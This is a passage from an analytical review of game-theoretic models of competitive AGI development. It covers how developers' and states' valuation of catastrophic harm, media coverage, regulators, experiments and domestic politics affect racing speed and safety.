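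| Internalised harm D | Critical number of developers | Disaster risk with 3 | Disaster risk with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 40% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 35% | 39% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% | 35% |
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 29% |

With five developers and D = 2, winning has an expected value of about −0.04. Losing is worth −0.70, because the loser suffers the same disasters and gets no prize, so every developer keeps racing. For developers who count more harm, the value of winning falls below zero with fewer rivals, even though their races are safer. In this version, racing at a negative expected value happens only to developers who count a disaster as a bigger loss than a safe win is a gain, so it is not a sign of indifference to harm.

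In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. This is probably because a firm with something to gain from AGI has less need for more speed once it is already fast, whereas a firm that races only because others do has to match their spending. The running example can't test this result, because its developers care about relative speed and the share of effort spent on safety, and doubling everyone's budget changes neither.

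If the critical number in their model also falls as firms count more harm, a limit on computing power could help or hurt depending on the firms' values. In the table, an industry of five firms is below the critical number when D is 1.5 and above it when D is 2. A regulator would need a fairly good estimate of D to know whether the industry was above or below the critical number, and nobody has such an estimate.

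Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, it does this partly by offering a safer route to AGI and partly by leading private firms to take more care. The second effect depends on what the firms want. Take the basic running example with e = 1 and D = 0, where two developers each have a speed of 0.33, and add a public project with a fixed speed of 0.1. If the developers mind losing to the project as much as losing to each other, they treat it as one more rival and speed up to 0.36. The risk of disaster barely falls, from 33.3% to 32.8%, and only because the careful project sometimes wins. If they instead value a safe public win as highly as their own, they slow to 0.28 and the risk falls to 25%. They slow down when their enmity towards the project is below about 0.63 and speed up when it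 is above. Who would own the public system, and on what terms private firms could use it, may therefore matter as much as how careful the project is.

In an earlier model by one of the three economists (Polborn 2025), adding players has the opposite effect and makes the race less reckless. The main danger comes from having at least two competitors. All players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently. Only the most reckless player determines whether that level is an equilibrium, so persuading the most careful developer to count more harm would not change the outcome.

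### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models what an AI lab gives up by slowing down. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for capability research. Its goal is to reach the end of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific domain. A lab's payoff is the product of three things: the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, a discount for finishing late, and the value of its business plus its chance of winning a commercial prize. The chance of winning the prize depends on when the lab finishes relative to its rivals.

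Delay has a benefit, because safety research continues in the meantime and makes every later stage less dangerous. Gan defines the *value of a month* as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. (A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H).) A racing lab accepts the extra month only if its value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. He calls this the lab's hurdle, and for three labs it comes to about 8.3% a month. Ordinary discounting supplies 0.25 points. Another 0.50 comes from the *hazard externality*, since each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5. A common rule that set the same research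 share for every lab would remove the last two parts and leave a hurdle of 0.25%, because the labs would bear the whole danger jointly and some lab would win the prize whatever the pace.

In the main scenario, racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they take 69 months with a 6% chance. The model produces only the figures for the common rule. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as is the number of companies, three. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of what is at stake, and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. He then chooses κ so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The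 contest therefore has to explain whatever discounting and the hazard externality do not, which is partly why it looks dominant. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest explains less than half of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two forces. Below about 12%, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed speed.

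A catastrophe costs Gan's labs their own stakes and nothing more. If each lab also counted an outside loss worth D times its stake, the hurdle would fall to

(Nr + κ(N − 1)π)/(1 + D)

Gan solved his model at several lower hurdles for other purposes, and his results show what different values of D would do.

| Internalised harm D | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
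|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The second row is equivalent to each lab counting all the danger from its own research instead of a third of it. So a fairly modest change in values would cut the risk by more than half. But to match the common rule through values alone, each lab would have to regard a catastrophe as 33 times as bad as losing everything it has at stake.

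All the labs would also have to change together. If one lab slows to the common-rule share on its own, the other two cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Gan finds one way to reach the coordinated pace without a rule or new values: every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves the whole industry closer to danger. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

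The prediction that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race follows from the hurdle. The Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight at companies, but sets no limit on speed. It does not change r, κ, π or N in Gan's formula. Audits might lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would use the extra margin to race faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

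This argument holds D at zero. An independent board committee that reads audit results might lead a company to count more of the harm, and raising D to 2 would have a larger effect than the fivefold increase in safety spending. There is no particular reason to expect a voluntary committee to raise D that much. But the model has no equation for how oversight affects a company's values, so its prediction about the Accord depends partly on the assumption that oversight has no effect on them.

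### When shared ruin drops out of the decision

One would expect a large enough catastrophe to deter anyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race to deploy AGI it deters nobody. Two states can each deploy first, at a cost I, for a prize worth V. The system is safe with probability s. If it is safe, the leader keeps most of the prize and the follower gets a share f, probably close to zero. If it is not, both lose D. Their payoffs are

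leader: (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)D − I

follower: fsV − (1 − s)D

The term (1 − s)D appears in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, the term cancels, and the state prefers to lead whenever the prize is worth more than

I/((1 − 2f)s)

This threshold does not depend on D. Suppose V = 1, f = 0, s = 0.8 and I = 0.1. A state deploys for any prize above 0.125. If D is 10, the expected payoff is −1.3 from deploying and −2 from letting the rival deploy, so the state deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes where a state deploys despite a negative expected payoff the *suicide region*. The region grows with D, because a larger disaster lowers the expected payoff from deploying without making either state less willing to deploy.

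In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back can expect to survive. Tan sets the state's payoff from waiting at about zero, so D stays in the comparison and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

In the running example, D also drops out of the comparison between winning and losing. But extra speed makes a developer's own system less safe, and the expected loss from that grows with D, so the equilibrium speed, e/(e + 2 + 2D), falls as D rises. If both systems' safety were fixed at 0.8 regardless of speed, going faster would improve a developer's odds of winning with no downside. Both developers would then go as fast as they could at any D, which is Tan's result.

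The difference comes from the assumption that an actor's choice does not affect the chance of disaster. Safety improves with research time in Tan's model. But a state deciding whether to deploy expects that if it holds back, its rival will immediately deploy an equally safe system, so waiting would protect nobody.

If the rival's system would be more or less safe, D comes back. For f = 0, the gain from leading becomes

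s(own)V − I + D(s(own) − s(rival))

Tan applies this formula to a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival. He calls the last term the "saviour premium" because the more such a state fears disaster, the more eager it is to deploy first. The same term can also make a state hold back. With V = 1, I = 0.1, D = 10 and its own safety at 0.8, a state gains 0.7 by leading an equally safe rival. Against a rival whose safety is 0.9, it loses 0.3 by leading and would rather wait. The rival might be safer simply because it would take longer to deploy if nobody were pressing it. So the effect of D depends on how safe the state believes its rival to be, and Tan's neutral result is the special case where the two are equally safe.

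This also bears on Tan's prediction that warning shots, meaning disasters short of extinction, will not slow the race because the winner still takes all. If a warning shot raises only D, the deployment threshold doesn't move. But an accident is also evidence that systems are less safe than people thought, and the threshold depends on s. Cutting s from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the threshold to 0.25, still far below the prize of 1. The states would stop only if s fell below 0.1, so the prediction is fairly robust within Tan's model. It fails in the running example, where safety rises from 0.67 to 0.80 if a warning shot raises D from 0 to 1 for two bitter rivals. If it raises D for only one of them, that developer's safety rises to 0.77 and its rival's to 0.70.

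Tan sees support for his model in 2024 and 2025, when the race between the United States and China sped up while experts were warning of extinction. This is weak evidence, since actors who counted very little harm in their decisions would have behaved the same way. He also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which cooperation is stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says their result differs from his because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it. That is a fair distinction, but it leaves open whether developers today are closer to the first situation or the second.

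Tan's two remedies both reduce what a state gains by leading instead of following. One gives the follower a larger share of the prize, as a windfall clause might. At f = 0.4, the threshold in the example rises from 0.125 to 0.625. The other is liability that falls only on whoever deploys. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, the combined loss of the two players, would eliminate the suicide region. He concedes that no court could collect after an existential disaster, but argues that the threat would still deter a state because it can't know in advance whether a failure would be existential or less severe.

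A developer's conscience could have the same effect as liability. An actor might suffer an extra loss, G, from having caused a disaster, on top of D, the loss it suffers whoever causes it. G would appear only in the leader's payoff, so it would not cancel. In the running example, adding G gives a speed of e/(e + 2 + 2D + 3G), so each unit of G slows the developers 1.5 times as much as a unit of D. Evidence that an executive or a president is frightened of AI is therefore not enough to forecast when they will deploy. In a race like Tan's, the forecast also requires evidence of whether they would feel worse if they caused the disaster themselves.

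## Adding users, media and regulators while objectives stay fixed

A developer that cuts corners on safety may lose customers, attract bad press or have to pay a fine. The race models described so far leave out the users, media and regulators who would impose those losses. Most of the models that include them use *evolutionary game theory*, which biologists developed to study animal behaviour. Developers, users and regulators in these models have fixed objectives but respond to one another, so safety investment can rise after a scandal and fall after a period without one.

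### How strategies spread

An equilibrium analysis usually assumes that each developer can work out its best reply to its rivals. Evolutionary game theory assumes much less. Each player in a population follows a simple strategy, such as "always develop safely". Players meet at random and collect payoffs, and from time to time one of them compares its payoff with another's. It copies the other's strategy with probability

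1/(1 + exp(−β(f(other) − f(own))))

where f is a payoff and β is how strongly payoffs influence copying. With β = 1, a player copies someone who earns 1 more than it does 73% of the time, and someone who earns 1 less 27% of the time. Players also switch at random now and then, so a strategy that has died out can return. For very large populations, modellers often use *replicator dynamics* instead, equations in which a strategy's share grows whenever it earns more than the average.

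The payoffs stay the same. A developer that sees its rivals profit from skipping tests may start skipping them too, but it minds an accident as much as before. Bowles's model of competing cultural traits uses similar mathematics, but in his model preferences spread. So whether an evolutionary model has fixed or shaped objectives depends on what the modeller assumes is spreading.

### When a race needs a regulator

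*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes W rounds of safe work to finish. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, so it needs only W/s rounds. Each round brings a small market benefit, b, which the developers share in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize, B. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In any round, an unsafe developer may also be found out and lose that round's benefit.

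When the race is short, the prize matters far more than market income. Han and colleagues average payoffs over rounds, so an unsafe developer's prize, which arrives sooner, counts s times as much. In units of B/W, a developer's payoffs are then roughly as follows.

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But for safety to spread by imitation, the safe row has to add up to more than the unsafe row, which requires p to be above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

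Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds, 0.33 and 0.78, the dilemma zone. Here all the developers would earn more if all were safe, yet unsafe development spreads, so a regulator that enforces safety makes them better off. Above 0.78, developers are safe anyway and regulation has no effect. Below 0.33, regulation lowers their average payoff, because they gain more from the extra speed of unsafe development than they lose from setbacks. If more than two developers compete in each race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone above it disappears, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

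In a long race, market income matters more than the distant prize, which can reverse the policy advice. With b = 4 and c = 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each if they avoid setbacks and detection. Without monitoring, unsafe development therefore pays more on average whenever p is below 0.5. Safe strategies can still take over at some of these risk levels, partly because some developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking at those levels, for instance by monitoring less.

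That advice depends on whose losses count. Welfare in this model is the average payoff of the developers, so harm to anyone else is left out. Suppose each setback in a short race also costs outsiders G times the prize. If a regulator counts that loss, the lower threshold becomes

(1 − 1/s)/(1 + 2G)

At s = 1.5 and G = 1, it falls from 0.33 to 0.11, and two-thirds of the region where regulation looked harmful becomes a region where it helps. If the developers also mind having caused the harm, as in the variant of Tan's model with a conscience, the upper threshold becomes

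(1 − 1/(3s))/(1 + 4G/3)

and falls from 0.78 to 0.33. A race with a 50% risk of a setback would then no longer need a regulator. The three zones are therefore partly a result of the fixed objective, and a modeller who uses them to advise on regulation should recalculate them for several values of G.

The model also has 100 developers copying one another, which is reasonable for a market for AI products but less so for the few companies at the frontier.

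### Why a regulator would enforce the rules

Han and colleagues treat detection as a fixed probability. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues instead model the regulator as a player with a choice and a budget. Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator.

| Actor | Choice | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Adopt the AI or not | b(U) if it is safe, εb(U) if it is not | A loss if ε is negative |
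| Developer | Safe or unsafe | b(P) if the user adopts | c(P) for safety, or u if punished |
| Regulator | Enforce or not | b(R) in funding if the user adopts | c(R) to enforce, v to punish |

Let X be the share of users who adopt, Y the share of developers who are safe and Z the share of regulators who enforce. A developer gains uXZ − c(P) by being safe instead of unsafe. A regulator that enforces gains

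−c(R) − X(1 − Y)v

which is always negative, because its funding depends on adoption and not on whether it enforces. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers then stop paying for safety. If unsafe AI is still useful (ε above 0), users adopt it anyway. If it does more harm than good, they abandon AI altogether. Heavier penalties don't help, since no regulator imposes them.

Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. The first is a government reward for each unsafe developer a regulator catches. Suppose every user adopts the technology, the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, c(R) and c(P) are both 0.5, and u is 1.5. Regulators then do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers careful, regulators stop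 enforcing because there are too few offenders to catch, and unsafe development returns. The reward can also fail completely if unsafe AI harms users, because they may never adopt the technology, leaving regulators with nothing to enforce.

The second remedy is for users to adopt AI only where the regulator has a good reputation, which makes the regulator's funding depend on its own conduct. If every user does this and every developer is safe, the regulator gains from enforcing as long as b(R) is larger than c(R). In simulations with b(R) = 4, enforcement, safe development and trust become established when c(R), the cost of enforcing, is 0.5, but not when it is 5. When enforcement is costly, selective users can even be worse off, because they turn down products that would have benefited them on balance. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, where testing a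 system requires scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

The regulator in this model cares about its funding and not about harm, so the model would need different payoffs to represent an official who enforces out of conviction.

### Coverage as a substitute for regulation

Users can be selective only if they have information. In 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI then removed the clauses. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* and ask whether media coverage could keep developers acting safely without a regulator.

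In this model, a user gains b(u) from adopting a safe product and loses a larger amount, c(u), from adopting an unsafe one. A developer earns b(c) from each adoption and pays c(c) to be safe. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two news outlets. One outlet is free and gives random verdicts. The other investigates developers, judges them correctly with probability q, and costs its users c(i).

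Only the followers of the investigative outlet treat safe and unsafe developers differently. They adopt a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If they make up a share F of all users, being safe pays when

F(2q − 1)b(c) > c(c)

With b(c) = 0.4 and c(c) = 0.1, this requires 31% of users to follow the outlet when q = 0.9 and 63% when q = 0.7. Below q = 0.625, developers would not benefit from being safe even if every user followed the outlet, because careful developers would lose too many customers to false alarms and careless developers would keep too many of theirs.

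High costs can have the same effect. In simulations with q = 0.9 and benefits of 0.4 to each side, safe development broke down when the cost of following the investigative outlet exceeded about 0.35 or the cost of safety exceeded about 0.25. These limits fall as coverage becomes less reliable.

Even accurate, cheap media coverage does not keep products reliably safe. Once most products are safe, users save money by adopting everything without checking. Careless developers then exploit them until checking becomes worthwhile again. Some populations never enter this cycle. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting mixes of strategies, and in 38.6% of them developers ended up unsafe and users adopted nothing. In one example, the cycle continued if half the developers were safe at the start, but the market collapsed if only 45% were. Smaller simulated populations could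 recover from a collapse because some players kept trying new strategies at random.

The mechanism also works only for harms that users can avoid by refusing the product. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give the example of a health chatbot that gives bad advice, and they leave out harm to society at large. Refusing the product would not protect anyone from a disaster in the developer's laboratory.

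Someone also has to want to investigate. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, extend the three-way game of Alalawi and colleagues by adding commentators who act in their own interest. A correct recommendation brings a commentator a reputational benefit, b(I), and a wrong one costs it c(w). Investigation costs c(I) and guarantees a correct recommendation, while a guess is wrong with probability p(w). If users are listening, investigating pays when

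p(w)(b(I) + c(w)) > c(I)

A commentator who can usually guess correctly therefore has little reason to investigate, and one without an audience has none.

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they investigate developers and users follow their advice, an unsafe developer sells nothing, so safety is profitable whenever the sale is worth more than the cost of safety, c(P). If they investigate regulators, users adopt any product that a strict regulator oversees, and an unsafe developer still makes the sale but pays the penalty. Safety then requires a penalty larger than c(P) and enough funding to make strictness worthwhile for the regulator. Investigating developers is therefore the more robust option in this model. However, Balabanova and colleagues assume that both kinds of investigation cost the same, and in practice it may be much easier to watch one regulator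 than dozens of developers.

### An experiment with people

These models assume that people copy the choices that earn more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, tested a version of Han and colleagues' race on people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every choice was unsafe.

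The experimenters recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but 56.4% of choices were unsafe at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected attitudes to risk to predict unsafe choices. Before racing, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but this choice did not predict how they raced.

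The experimenters added the 10% group later, after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model. The share of unsafe choices was higher in this group, at 64.0%, so people responded somewhat to risk. But they gave up a lot of money at the highest risk level. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose the safe option would expect 59 points each, compared with about 7 if both always chose the unsafe one.

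The results about race history come from exploratory analyses, which the experimenters chose after their predictions had failed. The clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. For a player who was roughly level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This link was weaker in the preregistered statistical model and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

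The experiment only slightly supports Stafford and colleagues' prediction that laggards take more risks, and the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead somewhat more likely to be unsafe again.

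To explain the results, the experimenters fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but the best fit has frequent random switching and a β of only 0.01. At that value, a player copies someone who earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, little better than chance. If the theory describes these players well, a payoff difference that large should strongly influence their behaviour.

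The experiment is weak evidence about how real developers behave. Its participants spent about 20 minutes on it for a few pounds, and had no boards, customers or regulators to answer to. Every group faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made people reckless. It also provides little evidence about safety objectives. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and nobody measured how much participants cared about harming others. So although the gamble didn't predict behaviour, this doesn't suggest that a company's concern for the public would be equally irrelevant.

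Language models don't seem to be good substitutes for human players in this race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven models play it. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its games did not have the same mix of patterns. Pham and colleagues grouped similar games into eleven types. People's games included all eleven, while three cautious types made up 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. Telling a model to be risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. In a separate test, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97%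 of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and such simulations are not a sound basis for estimating how developers would behave.

### When this kind of feedback is enough

The running example can include a simple version of media pressure. Suppose coverage costs a developer m prizes in lost sales for each unit of speed. The equilibrium speed becomes

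x = e/(e + 2 + 2D + 4m)

With e = 1 and D = 0, setting m at 0.5 raises safety from 0.67 to 0.80, the same increase as raising D from 0 to 1. But if reporters lose interest, safety falls back to 0.67, as it would if a court voided a windfall clause.

A model with feedback and fixed objectives is enough for forecasting a period in which the actors' goals are unlikely to change, such as the first year or two of a new audit rule. It can also help check whether a rule would sustain itself, as with the regulator that runs out of offenders to catch. These models produce cycles even though objectives stay fixed, which is another reason not to infer a change in values from a safety budget that rises and falls.

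This kind of feedback cannot represent people who come to care more about a harm after living through it, or voters who replace a government because of it. As with enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the modeller would have to change the numbers by hand, and the model would not predict when the change will happen or how long it will last.

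## Modelling how a state's safety objective is formed

Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, and Tan all model a state as a single player with given interests. This is convenient and may be accurate enough for a race lasting a few months. But a state's aims come from the people who govern it and the people they answer to, and a modeller can include some of those people. This requires estimating more parameters, but it allows enmity (e) and internalised harm (D) to change for reasons inside the model, such as an election. From here on, the two players in the running example are states A and B.

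### Where a state's aims might come from

Moravcsik (1997), in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, argues that the ideas and interests of domestic groups, and the institutions that give some groups more influence than others, shape what he calls state preferences, the basic purposes behind a government's strategy. He thinks these preferences matter more in world politics than how much power each state has. On this view, e and D depend on who has influence at home. The state's objective is therefore endogenous, though the theory takes the groups' own demands as given.

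Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, starts from a leader who must negotiate abroad and win approval at home at the same time, whether from a legislature or more informally. To the question of whether domestic politics determines international relations or the reverse, Putnam answers "Both, sometimes", and says the better questions are when and how. His theory adds other people, with their own values, who can block an agreement, and it doesn't require the leader's own e and D to change.

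Suppose A's president has D = 1, the senators whose votes she needs have D = 0.5, and everyone has e = 1. Without a treaty, both states have a speed of 0.20. A treaty that limits A to 0.05 and B to 0.10 would make a disaster much less likely but cut A's chance of winning from a half to a third. The president's payoff would rise from 0.20 to 0.23, but the senators' would fall from 0.30 to 0.275, so they vote the treaty down. Only people with D above about 0.71 would support it. An equal limit of 0.10 for both states would pass easily, because it reduces the danger without changing A's chance of winning.

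Political scientists call the set of agreements that would pass at home the negotiator's *win-set*. A small win-set can help in bargaining, since the president can truthfully tell B that her senate will accept only equal limits, but it also makes the talks more likely to fail. A modeller who gave state A a single D of 1 would wrongly predict that A would ratify the unequal treaty.

Alexander Wendt argues in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that anarchy, the absence of a world government, doesn't by itself make states enemies. States learn to see each other as enemies or friends from how they treat each other, which is why British missiles meant something different to the United States than Soviet ones did. In a race model, e would then depend on the history of the race.

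Wendt gives no equations, but a simple rule shows how his idea could work. Suppose each state accepts a speed of up to 0.2 from its rival as defensive. Its enmity rises after each round in which the rival exceeds that speed and falls after each round in which the rival goes slower. With D = 0, two states that start at e = 0.6 choose a speed of 0.23, which each sees as threatening, so enmity climbs to 1. Two states that start at e = 0.4 choose 0.17, and their enmity falls to 0. The value 0.5 is a *tipping point*, a level beyond which a change in values sustains itself after its cause is removed. With D = 1, speed stays below 0.2 at every enmity below 1, so enmity always fades unless it starts at the maximum. Under this rule, fear of a disaster can end a rivalry because it makes both sides behave less threateningly.

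### The realist reply

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, reply that states have little choice about any of this. In the classic version, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argues that states that fail to look after themselves suffer, so competition pushes them all towards similar behaviour. Moravcsik (2022) notes that almost all theories of international relations, including his own, assume anarchy, which forces states to rely on self-help. The dispute is over whether the need for self-help also determines what states want.

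The running example can show how large the punishment is. Two bitter rivals start at e = 1 and D = 0, and then A alone lowers its enmity to 0.5.

| | Both bitter | Only A milder |
|---|---|---|
| A wins safely | 33% | 33% |
| B wins safely | 33% | 39% |
| Disaster | 33% | 27% |

A wins the race 44% of the time instead of 50%, but its systems are safer when it wins, so its chance of a safe win hardly changes and all the gain goes to B. Whether this punishes A depends on how much A minds B's success, which e measures. The realist argument therefore also needs the claim that the loser of one race is less likely to survive the next.

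Losing an AGI race might not threaten the survival of a state with nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025) is a collection of papers commissioned by Perry World House and RAND. In it, James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive advantage from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, losing would harm a nuclear-armed state but not destroy it, and such states would have more room to choose their aims than realists suppose. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Leaders who think that losing means the end of their state will act as realists predict.

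### The government as a weighted sum

Of these theories, Moravcsik's is the easiest to write as a formula. *Taking Preferences Seriously* lists endogenous tariff theory, in which domestic interests shape trade policy, among the explanations that fit his approach. In the best-known model of this kind, published by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in 1994, a government sets tariffs to maximise campaign contributions plus some multiple of public welfare.

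The same form works for AI. Suppose a government answers to its voters and to a lobby of AI developers. Each unit of benefit to the lobby brings in contributions that the government values at 1. Each unit of benefit to the voters brings electoral support that it values at a. Then

D(government) = (aD(voters) + D(lobby))/(1 + a)

and the government's enmity is the same weighted average of the two groups' enmities. This follows from adding up the two groups' payoffs. If the government adds them with weights a and 1 and divides by the total, a safe win is still worth 1, and the other two outcomes take the weighted averages of e and D. The results can go straight into the equation for speed, x = e/(e + 2 + 2D).

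In the table, voters have D = 3, the lobby has D = 0.5, and everyone has e = 1. Both states have the same politics.

| Value of electoral support, a | Lobby's share of the weight | Government's D | Safety s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.5 | 0.88 |

If a rises from 0.25 to 1.5 in A alone, A's safety rises from 0.80 to 0.84. B's safety also rises, from 0.80 to 0.82, although B's politics have not changed. The chance of a disaster falls from 20% to 17%.

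The formula assumes that a safe win is worth as much to the lobby as to the voters, which favours the voters. If a win were worth ten times as much to the lobby, the lobby's weight would be 10 instead of 1, and at a = 1.5 the government's D would be 0.83 instead of 2. A lobby can therefore dominate AI policy without unusual access to officials, because it has much more at stake than the average voter. Some lobbies could raise the government's D. Insurers who expected to pay for AI accidents, for example, might have a higher D than the public, and a modeller can add them as a third group.

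### How the objective changes when voters' values don't

In the table, the government's D ranged from 1 to 2.5 even though nobody changed their mind and the voters' D stayed at 3. The value of electoral support rises when an election is near, as before the American midterms of November 2026, or when AI becomes an issue that decides people's votes. It falls when attention moves elsewhere. New campaign money raises the lobby's weight, so it has the opposite effect to an election. Voters may also want a different policy because they have revised their estimate of the danger.

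An election can also bring in a party that answers to different people. Suppose control in each state alternates between a party with D = 0 and one with D = 2, with e = 1 throughout. Average safety is then about 0.76, whether or not the two states change governments at the same time. A government with D = 1 would have safety of 0.80, so a modeller who averages the parties' values of D will slightly overestimate safety. This happens because the indifferent party lowers safety by more than the cautious one raises it.

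If a scandal changes only the weights, a government's safety objective should return to its earlier level once voters stop paying attention. Repeated polls could help distinguish this from a change in voters' values. If a government becomes more cautious while its voters give the same answers, it has probably changed the weights.

### What citizens in seven countries prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide some of the best evidence on what voters want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

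Lundgren and Tallberg used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choices. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

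Aiming at safety instead of innovation made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. On average, people also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety was similar in all three areas. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but leaving them out made little difference.

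Among the countries surveyed, Chinese respondents most strongly supported regulating AI, averaging 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, and most strongly preferred government over firms. Their preference for safety over innovation was weak and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.072), although it was significant without the survey weights. They also preferred national to international regulation. American respondents clearly preferred safety to innovation but were split between national and international rules. In Putnam's terms, this is a bad sign for a treaty, since the publics of the two leading AI powers are the least keen on international regulation. Public opinion matters less in China, where no electorate has to approve a treaty.

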